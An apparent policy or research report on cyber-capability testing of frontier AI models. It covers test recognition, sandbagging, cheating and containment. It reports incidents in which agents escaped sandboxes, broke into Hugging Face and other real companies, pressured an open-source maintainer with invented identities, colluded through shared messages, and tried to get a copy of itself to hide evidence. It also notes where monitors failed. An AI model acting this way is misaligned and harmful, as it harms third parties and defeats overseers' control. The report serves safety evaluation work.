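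AISI released Transect in October 2026 to help with such long transcripts. It is built on Inspect Scout and turns a transcript into an interactive report. The tester describes the task and lists the kinds of behaviour to look for, and a language model labels the agent's turns accordingly. The report shows these labels on a timeline, along with errors, token use and the work of any sub-agents (copies to which the main agent delegates tasks). A reviewer can check a label by clicking through to the original passage.

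Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on an AI research task that had generated almost 13 million tokens. The timeline showed that the agents had spent most of their effort on routine operations and writing the paper, with little sign of sustained work on hypotheses. A similar report on a cyber range could show where an agent got stuck or when it left the permitted network. The labels can still be wrong, and two testers who define the behaviours differently may reach different conclusions from the same transcript. Transect lets them save and reuse their definitions, which at least makes these differences visible.

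### Models that recognise a test

Modern models often notice that they are in a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned extensively about the evaluation environment. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had placed in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

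A model can recognize from small details that it is being tested. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark".

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a more serious problem for studies of what it tends to do than for tests of what it can do. A CTF is obviously an exercise, since real companies don't hide flags for intruders to submit, but a model can recognise this and still try its best. The extensive cheating suggests that models were trying hard to score. Even if they tried hard in most attempts, they could still have held back on a few tasks that seemed especially dangerous.

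A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms, gets the same score as one that lacks the skill. In December 2025, AISI published an "auditing game", an exercise in which one team hides a behaviour and another tries to find it, to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. None of the findings on cheating or test recognition described here shows a model deliberately failing a cyber test. A model that solves 95% of a suite can't be hiding much ability on those tasks, though it could still be hiding ability on harder ones. Sandbagging is therefore most worrying when a low score is the main evidence that a model is below a threshold.

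Models can also mistake real things for part of a test, or the reverse. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that considered whether its surroundings were real, concluded that they probably were, and still treated real developers as part of the exercise. Testers therefore can't infer how a model will behave from the doubts it writes down.

METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. This concern has some basis, because the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

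### Whether private tasks and automated review are enough

A tester might reply that these problems are largely solved, because agents can't look up the answers to unpublished tasks and automated readers can flag most of the remaining cheating for people to check. The low rate of successful cheating on Cybench supports this view, as does AISI's statement that its published scores contain no known cheating.

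Private tasks remove most of the risk from leaked answers if the tester also keeps the answers out of the test environment. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a flag in a configuration file. Keeping tasks private helps much less against scoring faults, which explains how CAISI's partly private benchmark could have a higher rate of successful cheating than the public Cybench.

Restricting internet access prevents many shortcuts that inflate scores, but it can make the test less realistic. Blocking too much may make scores too low. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* notes that agents also use the internet legitimately, to install software or read documentation. In its cyber tests, CAISI now allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites. AISI used to give agents open internet access in some tests because attackers have it, but tightened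 this after agents acted against real people during an evaluation.

Clear rules help too, and they take little effort to write. CAISI found that its Cybench instructions had never forbidden agents to look up solutions, while its CVE-Bench instructions forbade research that a human expert would reasonably do. Rewriting the instructions also reduced false alarms from the automated readers. Testers can write clear rules before they receive a model.

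The reply is therefore mostly right about short tasks with a known solution and reliable scoring. It is weaker for long ranges, where there may be no intended solution to compare with, the automated readers are less reliable, and the result depends on a few attempts. It also does not cover sandbagging, which private tasks do not prevent and which may leave no trace in a transcript.

Testers can check an automated transcript scanner only against kinds of cheating that someone has already found, so its measured accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will detect new ones. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, and that pressure to publish quickly may leave too little time for checking.

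Testers can recover some of that time by reading transcripts while the test is running. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute now monitors evaluations in real time, mainly for security. The same monitoring could reveal a loophole after the first attempt, so that testers can fix it before the remaining attempts begin. This works only if the attempts run one after another. A tester who runs ten attempts in parallel to save time may have to repeat all ten.

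## What test scores say about real attacks

A model that solves a task honestly has only shown what it can do on the tester's computers, while capability thresholds describe the world outside. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for instance, one way for a model to reach the company's "Critical" level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. To conclude from a high score that a release would cause harm, a developer has to accept four claims:

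1. The model solved the task with the skill that the testers wanted to measure.
2. The task stands for a stage of a real attack.
3. That stage was holding attackers back.
4. Attackers would use the model for it.

If any of these is false, a high score may lead to little harm. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tested every stage of an attack where the model could help and gave the model a fair chance at each.

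### How agents get the flag

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines the first claim by tracing the techniques that six models used on four sets of capture-the-flag challenges. It separates flags that agents recovered through a genuine attack from those they reached by a shortcut. The agent got as far as exploiting a weakness in 89% of the genuine recoveries, compared with 42% of the shortcuts. The median share of genuine recoveries was 86% on CTFTiny and 62% on Cybench.

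Most of the Cybench shortcuts were probably not leaked answers, since CAISI found successful lookups in only a tiny share of its own Cybench attempts. An agent can follow every rule and still reach a flag without the exploit the task's author intended. Before claiming that a model can exploit software, testers should therefore check for the exploit as well as the flag.

### Which stages hold attackers back

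Even a genuine exploit matters less if attackers already found that part of an attack easy. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose that testers start from whole attacks and look for the stages that require a lot of resources. They use a standard breakdown of an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage.

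"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches, to choose seven common kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of zero-days. For each kind, it uses breach timelines and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise, and then picks tests for those stages. The tests are meant to estimate how much of that time, effort and expertise a model would save attackers, based on its speed, its success rate and the expertise its user needs.

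A simple formula shows why the choice of stage matters. If a stage accounts for a share f of the cost of an attack, and a model makes that stage s times cheaper, the attack costs this fraction of what it did before:

remaining cost = 1 − f + f ÷ s

If writing emails is 5% of the cost of a phishing operation, a model that writes them for free saves the attacker 5%. If finding a flaw is 80% of the cost of another attack, a model that cuts that cost by 90% saves 72%. The other stages then make up most of the remaining cost, so testers have to look for the bottleneck again.

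Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that these cost estimates are subjective. They are also based on attacks by people, and a different route may be cheaper for an AI agent.

Their test results are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with at most 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of 50. It succeeded at 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and attribution but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. About a year and a half later, Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed the reverse pattern, with evasion as the model's weak point. The two sets of tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but exploitation no longer looks like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues had already warned that testers paid too little attention to evasion.

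*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that capability tests alone can't measure risk, because a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate both how often it will occur and its consequences. A benchmark identifies a hazard but provides little information about how often attackers will use the capability. That depends on whether the model saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection.

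Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and language models write fluent emails cheaply. Another group's count of phishing fell sharply that year when a provider of free web domains shut down, which suggests that writing the emails had not been the bottleneck. Some scammers may prefer clumsy emails because only the most gullible people answer them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that attackers may simply have been slow to adopt the technology.

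Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked three models 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might put to a chatbot. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests, and the best answered 55% correctly. The two researchers still judged the risk to be moderate, because the answers sped up known techniques without letting a complete novice carry out an attack.

### How much a model helps people of different skill

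That last judgement has not held up well. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for AISI at the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking challenges, half of them with chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, but most of the study's estimated effects were not statistically significant.

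In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a ready-made agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when processes stalled.

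Unlike the earlier trial, this test did not involve novices, so the claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a reasonable one. Some of the times may also be too low, because one model used progress that another model had already made on the target. Even so, the change is large, since people with chatbots had failed the harder challenges after up to eight hours of work.

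Lukošiūtė and Swanda's method of assessing risk still makes sense, but by their criteria the risk has risen. The attack is cheap and requires little expertise, and a ready-made agent removes the need for custom scaffolds, which they had named as a barrier to adoption.

Studies of AI assistance disagree about who gains most. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) found that AI helped novices understand unfamiliar programs as well as experts did, but that false alarms made it least useful for finding vulnerabilities. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, with 120 teams that had AI agents and 958 that didn't. According to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*, the teams with AI had a solve rate 3.2 times as high overall, but only 1.7 times as high among the top 5%. The smaller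 advantage among top teams suggests that AI helps weaker teams more, but some weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower because they couldn't direct their agents well. Teams chose whether to use AI, so skill may explain part of the difference.

All of this concerns people working with a model. As agents need less direction, the user's skill should matter less, and a capability test of the agent alone becomes a better measure of what a novice could do with it.

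Attackers still have to get past a released model's safeguards. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a study of ten models from mid-2025, found that models rarely refused when the user split a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps. Newer safeguards may be better at recognising this, but a developer can't find out by testing capabilities with the safeguards off.

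### What the ranges leave out

Capability tests also leave out most of what a defender would do. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, had automated protection on its machines. But it had no security team to investigate alerts and no person or AI to respond to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026). AISI also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well with the range's virtual machines.

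If nobody acts on alerts, an agent can make as much noise as it likes. Suppose that each of its actions has a chance d of alerting someone who then stops the attack. The chance of completing n actions unnoticed is

(1 − d)^n

If each action had only a 0.5% chance of being noticed, an attack of 500 actions would go unnoticed about 8% of the time. A careful attacker would do better by choosing quieter methods, but an agent tested on an undefended range has no reason to look for them. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget, so a team that noticed the intrusion early would have had hours to respond.

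Other omissions may have made Zero Energy harder to attack than a real company. The range was small and lacked the real users and neglected old systems that often give attackers a way in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, suggested that the range's network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, but he did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

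Judging by the range results, the best models can probably take over a poorly monitored network once they have a foothold, but the results don't show how those models would do against a security team that responds quickly.

### Tests with active defenders

A few tests include defences. In *AgentCyberRange*, some agents altered their malicious code to get past the protection on the target machines. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added AI defenders that strengthened the machines, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. It ran the same scenarios with and without these defenders.

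| Scenario | Result without a defender | Result with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 6 machines | Attacker captured every flag | No flags |
| Larger network, 30 machines | Attacker captured every flag | No flags |
| Military intelligence network | Attacker took over all 16 machines | No machines |
| Company network | Attacker took over 11 of 13 machines | About 6 machines |

The first two rows show the best of several defensive strategies. In one strategy, a single defender had full control of every machine and could apply the same protections to all of them. Attacks on the first two networks also ended after 60 minutes, so a defender who only delayed the attacker could appear to have stopped it.

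Defenders both patch flaws and detect attacks. If a defender closes the flaw before the attacker uses it, the result shows that patching works but reveals little about whether the attacker could evade detection. To measure evasion, a tester would have to leave some flaws open and let the defender respond only to what it detects.

The result also depends on the defender's skill. On the company network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But the smaller model then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 machines, as many as with no defender. The researchers work for companies that sell security AI and cyber ranges, so they have an interest in showing that defenders help. They reported this failure too.

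A model's success against a good defender would be strong evidence that releasing it is dangerous, but failure would be weaker evidence of safety, because many real organisations have worse defences or defences that nobody monitors at night.

### Evidence from real systems

Tests on real software avoid some of these doubts, since a working exploit for a current program is itself part of a real attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff had several models search a test version of the institute's own cloud platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several real problems.

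Findings like these help defenders only if maintainers repair the flaws and users install the patches before attackers have a comparable model. Haigh estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag the best models by 4 to 6 months, and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If users never install a patch, attackers can still exploit the flaw, and the published repair may even help them find it.

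Documented misuse shows more directly what attackers do, but usually after a delay. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025. A model helped the attackers do reconnaissance, write exploits, plan movement through networks and handle data. People chose the targets, checked the model's output and made the key decisions. The model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist. The campaign shows that skilled attackers found the model worth using, but it doesn't show that the model could have replaced them.

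More recently, Engadget mentioned that an AI-powered hack had disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. It gave no details of what the AI did, so the case is weak evidence about model capability.

A lack of known attacks is even weaker evidence. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that developers can't see how people use open-weight models, which attackers may prefer because their safeguards are easier to remove. A model that nobody outside the developer has used has no record of misuse, so the developer has to rely on tests.

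### Whether quick tests warn early

Sperisen and colleagues want the tests to include active defenders but acknowledge that this would make them much more complex and expensive to build. The tests would also take longer to run, because the tester needs attempts with and without the defender to measure its effect. Each kind may need more attempts too, since the defender's behaviour varies as well as the attacker's. In April 2026, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Nearly eight months later, when it published the Zero Energy results, its hardest range still had no incident response.

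Narrow tests are much faster, and they may reveal dangerous capabilities before attackers can use them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss this objection to their own argument: if nobody can predict which skills attackers will adopt, testers should measure many skills and watch for sudden gains. They reply that researchers have limited time and still need to choose the skills most likely to matter.

The early-warning argument works only if scores on narrow tests track performance on harder ones. A developer needs to know whether a new model with a better narrow score than its rivals will also be better at whole attacks. Scores on both kinds of test have risen since 2024, but that doesn't show this, because any two things that improve over time will correlate.

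Published results allow a rough estimate of how much warning narrow tasks give. According to Irregular, success on its hardest narrow tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to about 60% by late autumn, when models still struggled in large, open-ended environments. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in results that AISI published the following April, so the narrow tasks gave perhaps five months' warning. This is a single case, and different organisations ran the two tests.

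A comparison by AISI is more informative because it used both kinds of test on the same model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only about as well as Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, on cyber ranges. The narrow tasks therefore made GLM-5.2 look about three months more advanced than the ranges did. That is accurate enough for an early warning, but not for deciding whether a model is just above or below a threshold.

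The relationship becomes much less useful when narrow scores are high. If an attack has k steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the attack with probability

p^k

In a 32-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has about a 3% chance of completing the attack, while one that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 73% chance. These figures exaggerate the effect, because real agents can retry a failed step and steps differ in difficulty. But they show how a small gain on narrow tasks can hide a large gain in the ability to complete a whole attack. On Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% for network attacks and 85% for exploitation, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for both. But Sol never completed Zero Energy, while Astra completed it every time.

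So a jump in quick-test scores is a good reason to prepare a range and tighten safeguards, but a small change near the top of the scale doesn't justify less caution. Evasion tasks may be the most useful quick tests at the moment, since GPT-6 Astra solved only about half of Irregular's and undefended ranges hardly measure this skill. But a short evasion task can't show whether an agent would remain unnoticed through 15 hours of an attack. Testing that requires a range with a defender who is watching for the agent.

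## Keeping the tested models contained

The more closely a test resembles a real attack, the more harm an agent can do if it attacks a system outside the test, such as a real company's network. To see a model's full ability, testers give it hacking tools and many hours to use them. They sometimes add internet access, because real attackers have it, and they switch off the cyber classifiers that would normally block an attack.

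Testers run an AI agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warned in August 2025 that more capable models are harder to evaluate safely. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all disclosed that agents had attacked real people or organisations during cyber tests.

### The incidents of 2026

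In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal service that held copies of public packages. On 8 July, agents exploited an unknown flaw in that service and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have solutions to their tasks. According to OpenAI, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

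OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack. It had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised against stopping the evaluation. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the package service. It blocked the route they had used and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day. METR and Redwood Research, a second safety research group, reviewed the incident independently. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), however, OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the earlier warnings.

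OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were attempting CTFs in a test environment run by Irregular. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

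In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks.

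Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, so a model had reached the internet in this way about six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It now thinks the models were also reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

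AISI's incident happened between 25 and 28 July, during 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself, but on 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers through general network monitoring and ended all the runs within an hour.

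These incidents call for different remedies. OpenAI's sandbox had an unknown flaw, so OpenAI needed more layers of protection and a faster response. In Anthropic's case, someone could have found the open connection by checking for it before the test. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

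Poor containment can also spoil the measurements. One of AISI's agents left public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents exchanged notes and credentials through the package service. If the first agent leaves a solution for the next nine, the attempts are no longer independent, and ten successes show only that one agent found the solution.

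### How long testing stopped

All three organisations paused some of their work while they fixed these problems.

| Organisation | What it paused | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Highest-risk cyber evaluations | 28 July | About 1 October |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | 23 July | By 31 August |
| Anthropic | Internal cyber evaluations | 23 July | After a brief pause |
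| OpenAI | Research work in which models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet | After the July incident | One workload at a time, with some still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | 1 October for training and internal use |

AISI's pause of about nine weeks was the longest of those with clear dates. Anthropic's external tests stopped for at most five and a half weeks. Reuters reported that the company described this pause as lasting "several weeks".

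OpenAI's first pause has no single end date, because the company assessed each workload before letting it resume. By 18 August, some evaluations of GPT-6 Astra met the new standards but many Astra workloads were still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the secured systems. The second pause followed another incident, in which a model used a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. Training restarted on 1 October, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, so this pause lasted less than a month.

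Model development continued in the meantime. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by more than a third in nine weeks. At least one major release fell within AISI's pause. According to AFP, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September.

AISI could still test Astra in simulations. On 28 September, it reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. AISI did not publish Astra's results on Zero Energy until 1 December, almost three months after the release began. The pause can explain only part of that delay, because AISI had been able to resume most of its testing two months earlier.

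### What AISI changed

AISI had promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk tests. On 1 October, it announced that it had made them with support from the NCSC.

The first measure was tighter control of internet access. AISI already allowed only selected network connections in its other evaluations and had planned the same controls for its cyber ranges. Its staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. The second measure was real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test.

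The third was to redesign the tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. This includes checking that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain why agents broke out of the task, because they also did so in runs with correct instructions.

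AISI described these changes as the first phase of its work, and it could resume most but not all of its evaluations. By August, it had also started auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and was arranging an independent review by METR.

Testers can't easily check that the hardest tasks are solvable. Nobody could confirm that Zero Energy had a solution until a model found one. The check matters because an agent that can't find a solution is more likely to look for one outside the range. But testers who exclude tasks they can't confirm lose the best way to find a model's limits, so it makes more sense to keep those tasks and run them under the strictest containment.

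### How the safeguards affect results

Without internet access, a model may score lower because it cannot look up answers or because it lacks tools that an attacker would have. The test understates the model's ability only in the second case. Results from narrow tests, including AISI's time horizons, should be less affected because those tests already had strict network controls. On the ranges, a difference in scores between a model from June and one from November may now be partly due to the tighter controls.

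Testers could estimate the effect of restricting access by running an older model on the same tasks with open access and with restricted access. If its success rate fell from 60% to 50%, they would need about 390 attempts under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for short CTFs but not for ranges that take a day per attempt. Running the model with open access would also bring back the risk that the new controls are meant to remove. Restricted access may reduce the success rate less for the strongest models, since the Astra models built or repaired their own tools on Zero Energy.

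Live monitoring leaves the task unchanged, but it can interrupt legitimate attempts because an agent probing the target for weaknesses can resemble one probing the sandbox. Suppose a monitor wrongly ends an attempt once in every 1,000 actions, and an attempt takes 500 actions. The monitor would then stop about 39% of attempts by mistake. If testers counted these as failures, a model with a true success rate of 60% would score about 36%. Testers can repeat the stopped attempts instead, but each repeat on a long cyber range takes about another day.

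Anthropic's monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's system alerts its staff, who must pause the work if they can't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI's approach ends fewer attempts because of false alarms, but the agent can continue while staff check.

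When OpenAI replayed July's Hugging Face incident with its new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, which would have left more than 30 hours to stop them before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is a favourable test, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. The September incident is better evidence, because the system flagged it within 15 minutes while it was happening. An agent that reached a poorly protected target straight away could still do damage before anyone intervened.

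In Anthropic's tests, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. A monitor that checks the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. A monitor for cyber tests should therefore check network connections and actions as well as what the model writes.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. On a fixed computing budget, a tester who could run 12 attempts without monitoring could run ten with it. That loss is small compared with a pause of several weeks.

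Clear instructions take even less effort. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase limits as instructions. For example, testers should tell the model not to access the internet instead of saying that it has no access. If it does have access, the model may treat real systems as part of the exercise, as happened in Anthropic's incidents. But real attackers don't follow such limits. If testers forbid attacks through outside suppliers, they learn nothing about the model's skill at those attacks unless they also simulate the suppliers.

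Checking the sandbox is probably the slowest of Anthropic's new requirements. Before an evaluation, the tester should have the model being tested look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision. Anthropic recommends doing this at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Testers can look for obvious weaknesses earlier with an older model, but the full check requires the new one, so it uses some of the time available for testing.

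Better-behaved models would reduce the need for these containment measures. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Both did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems. Even so, 30% is far too high for testers to rely on models to avoid causing harm.

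### Where to run the most dangerous tests

Testers could give agents offline copies of the internet resources they need, such as software packages and documentation. This keeps much of the realism and makes attempts easier to compare, because every agent has the same material. The copies must not be connected to the internet, even indirectly. OpenAI's package service was meant to spare agents a direct internet connection, but the service was itself connected, and agents got out through it. A fixed set of files removes that route, though it goes out of date and someone has to check that nothing is missing. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent whose training task depended on files it could not reach tried to break into the package service to get them.

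Fully isolated facilities offer stronger protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now trains its most advanced models in a computing cluster cut off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Even so, METR and Redwood reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. A flaw in one layer need not let an agent out if the other layers hold, but such findings suggest that testers need to keep working on isolation after they have built it.

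Complete isolation is harder for outside testers because they usually reach a model through a connection to the developer's computers. Anthropic's rules therefore allow that one connection. To remove it, the developer would have to give the tester a copy of the model, which someone could steal, or let the tester work at the developer's site. Working on site would be safer, but the tester would then depend on the developer's systems and staff.

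A shared secure site could spare each tester from building and checking its own facility, but a mistake there would affect everyone who uses it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced the disclosures by its customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. If a shared site had to close for nine weeks, every tester that relied on it would have to stop. The commentary recommends that evaluators record the configuration behind each run. Testers could then repeat only the runs affected by a fault.

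Testers could get much of the benefit by sharing designs and checks while running their tests on separate machines. In October, three American agencies published voluntary practices consistent with this approach. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists single-use infrastructure, a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored gateway for any access an agent needs. Discarding the infrastructure after each attempt also prevents agents from leaving one another messages there. After an incident, operators should check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. If each layer has a shutdown plan and tested backups, a tester may be able to fix one fault without halting every evaluation.

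Similar precautions are necessary outside cyber testing. In October 2026, agents in an alignment evaluation, which tests how models tend to behave, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents reached no private data, and the company Trajectory Labs was involved in all three events.

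For most cyber tests, the best compromise is probably a sandbox with no internet connection, a fixed set of offline resources and a live monitor. Testers can prepare nearly all of this before a model arrives. They could reserve internet access for a few attempts that need it, and run those one at a time with a person watching. Those attempts would be slow, and there would be too few of them to rule out a rare success.

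## How long outside testers get before release

Testers need enough time with a model to run slow, closely supervised attempts. For most models with a published figure, outside testers had between three working days and three weeks, and often about a week. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these figures from developers' system cards and testers' reports. miclchen compiled the list with Claude and checked only some of the entries, so individual figures may be wrong. Developers often publish no dates, and the unpublished testing periods could be longer or shorter. SecureBio, one of the testers below, tests models on biology.

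| Model and release | Outside tester | Time with the model | Version tested and other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months before launch | Several snapshots; length inferred from the dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR had the smaller o1-mini for 12 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Version not stated |
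| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI and METR give different figures |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint arrived four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | Early snapshot; Anthropic called it "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Preliminary findings after ten days |
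| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Pre-release snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Included at least 2 to 3 days of expert probing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Version not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Version not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints; biology only |

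None of these testing periods was for cyber tests alone. METR mainly tests software and research skills, and AISI's published findings on the Opus 4.5 snapshot concern alignment. The table therefore shows how much time developers give outside testers, and a full cyber test may need more. METR's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided but not how long METR had access to the model.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. The table partly supports both accounts. Testers had GPT-4o for months, but METR had o1-preview for only six days in September 2024 and o3 for two to three weeks in April 2025. Automation reduces the work people have to do, but it doesn't shorten the time a model needs for a long attempt at a cyber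 range.

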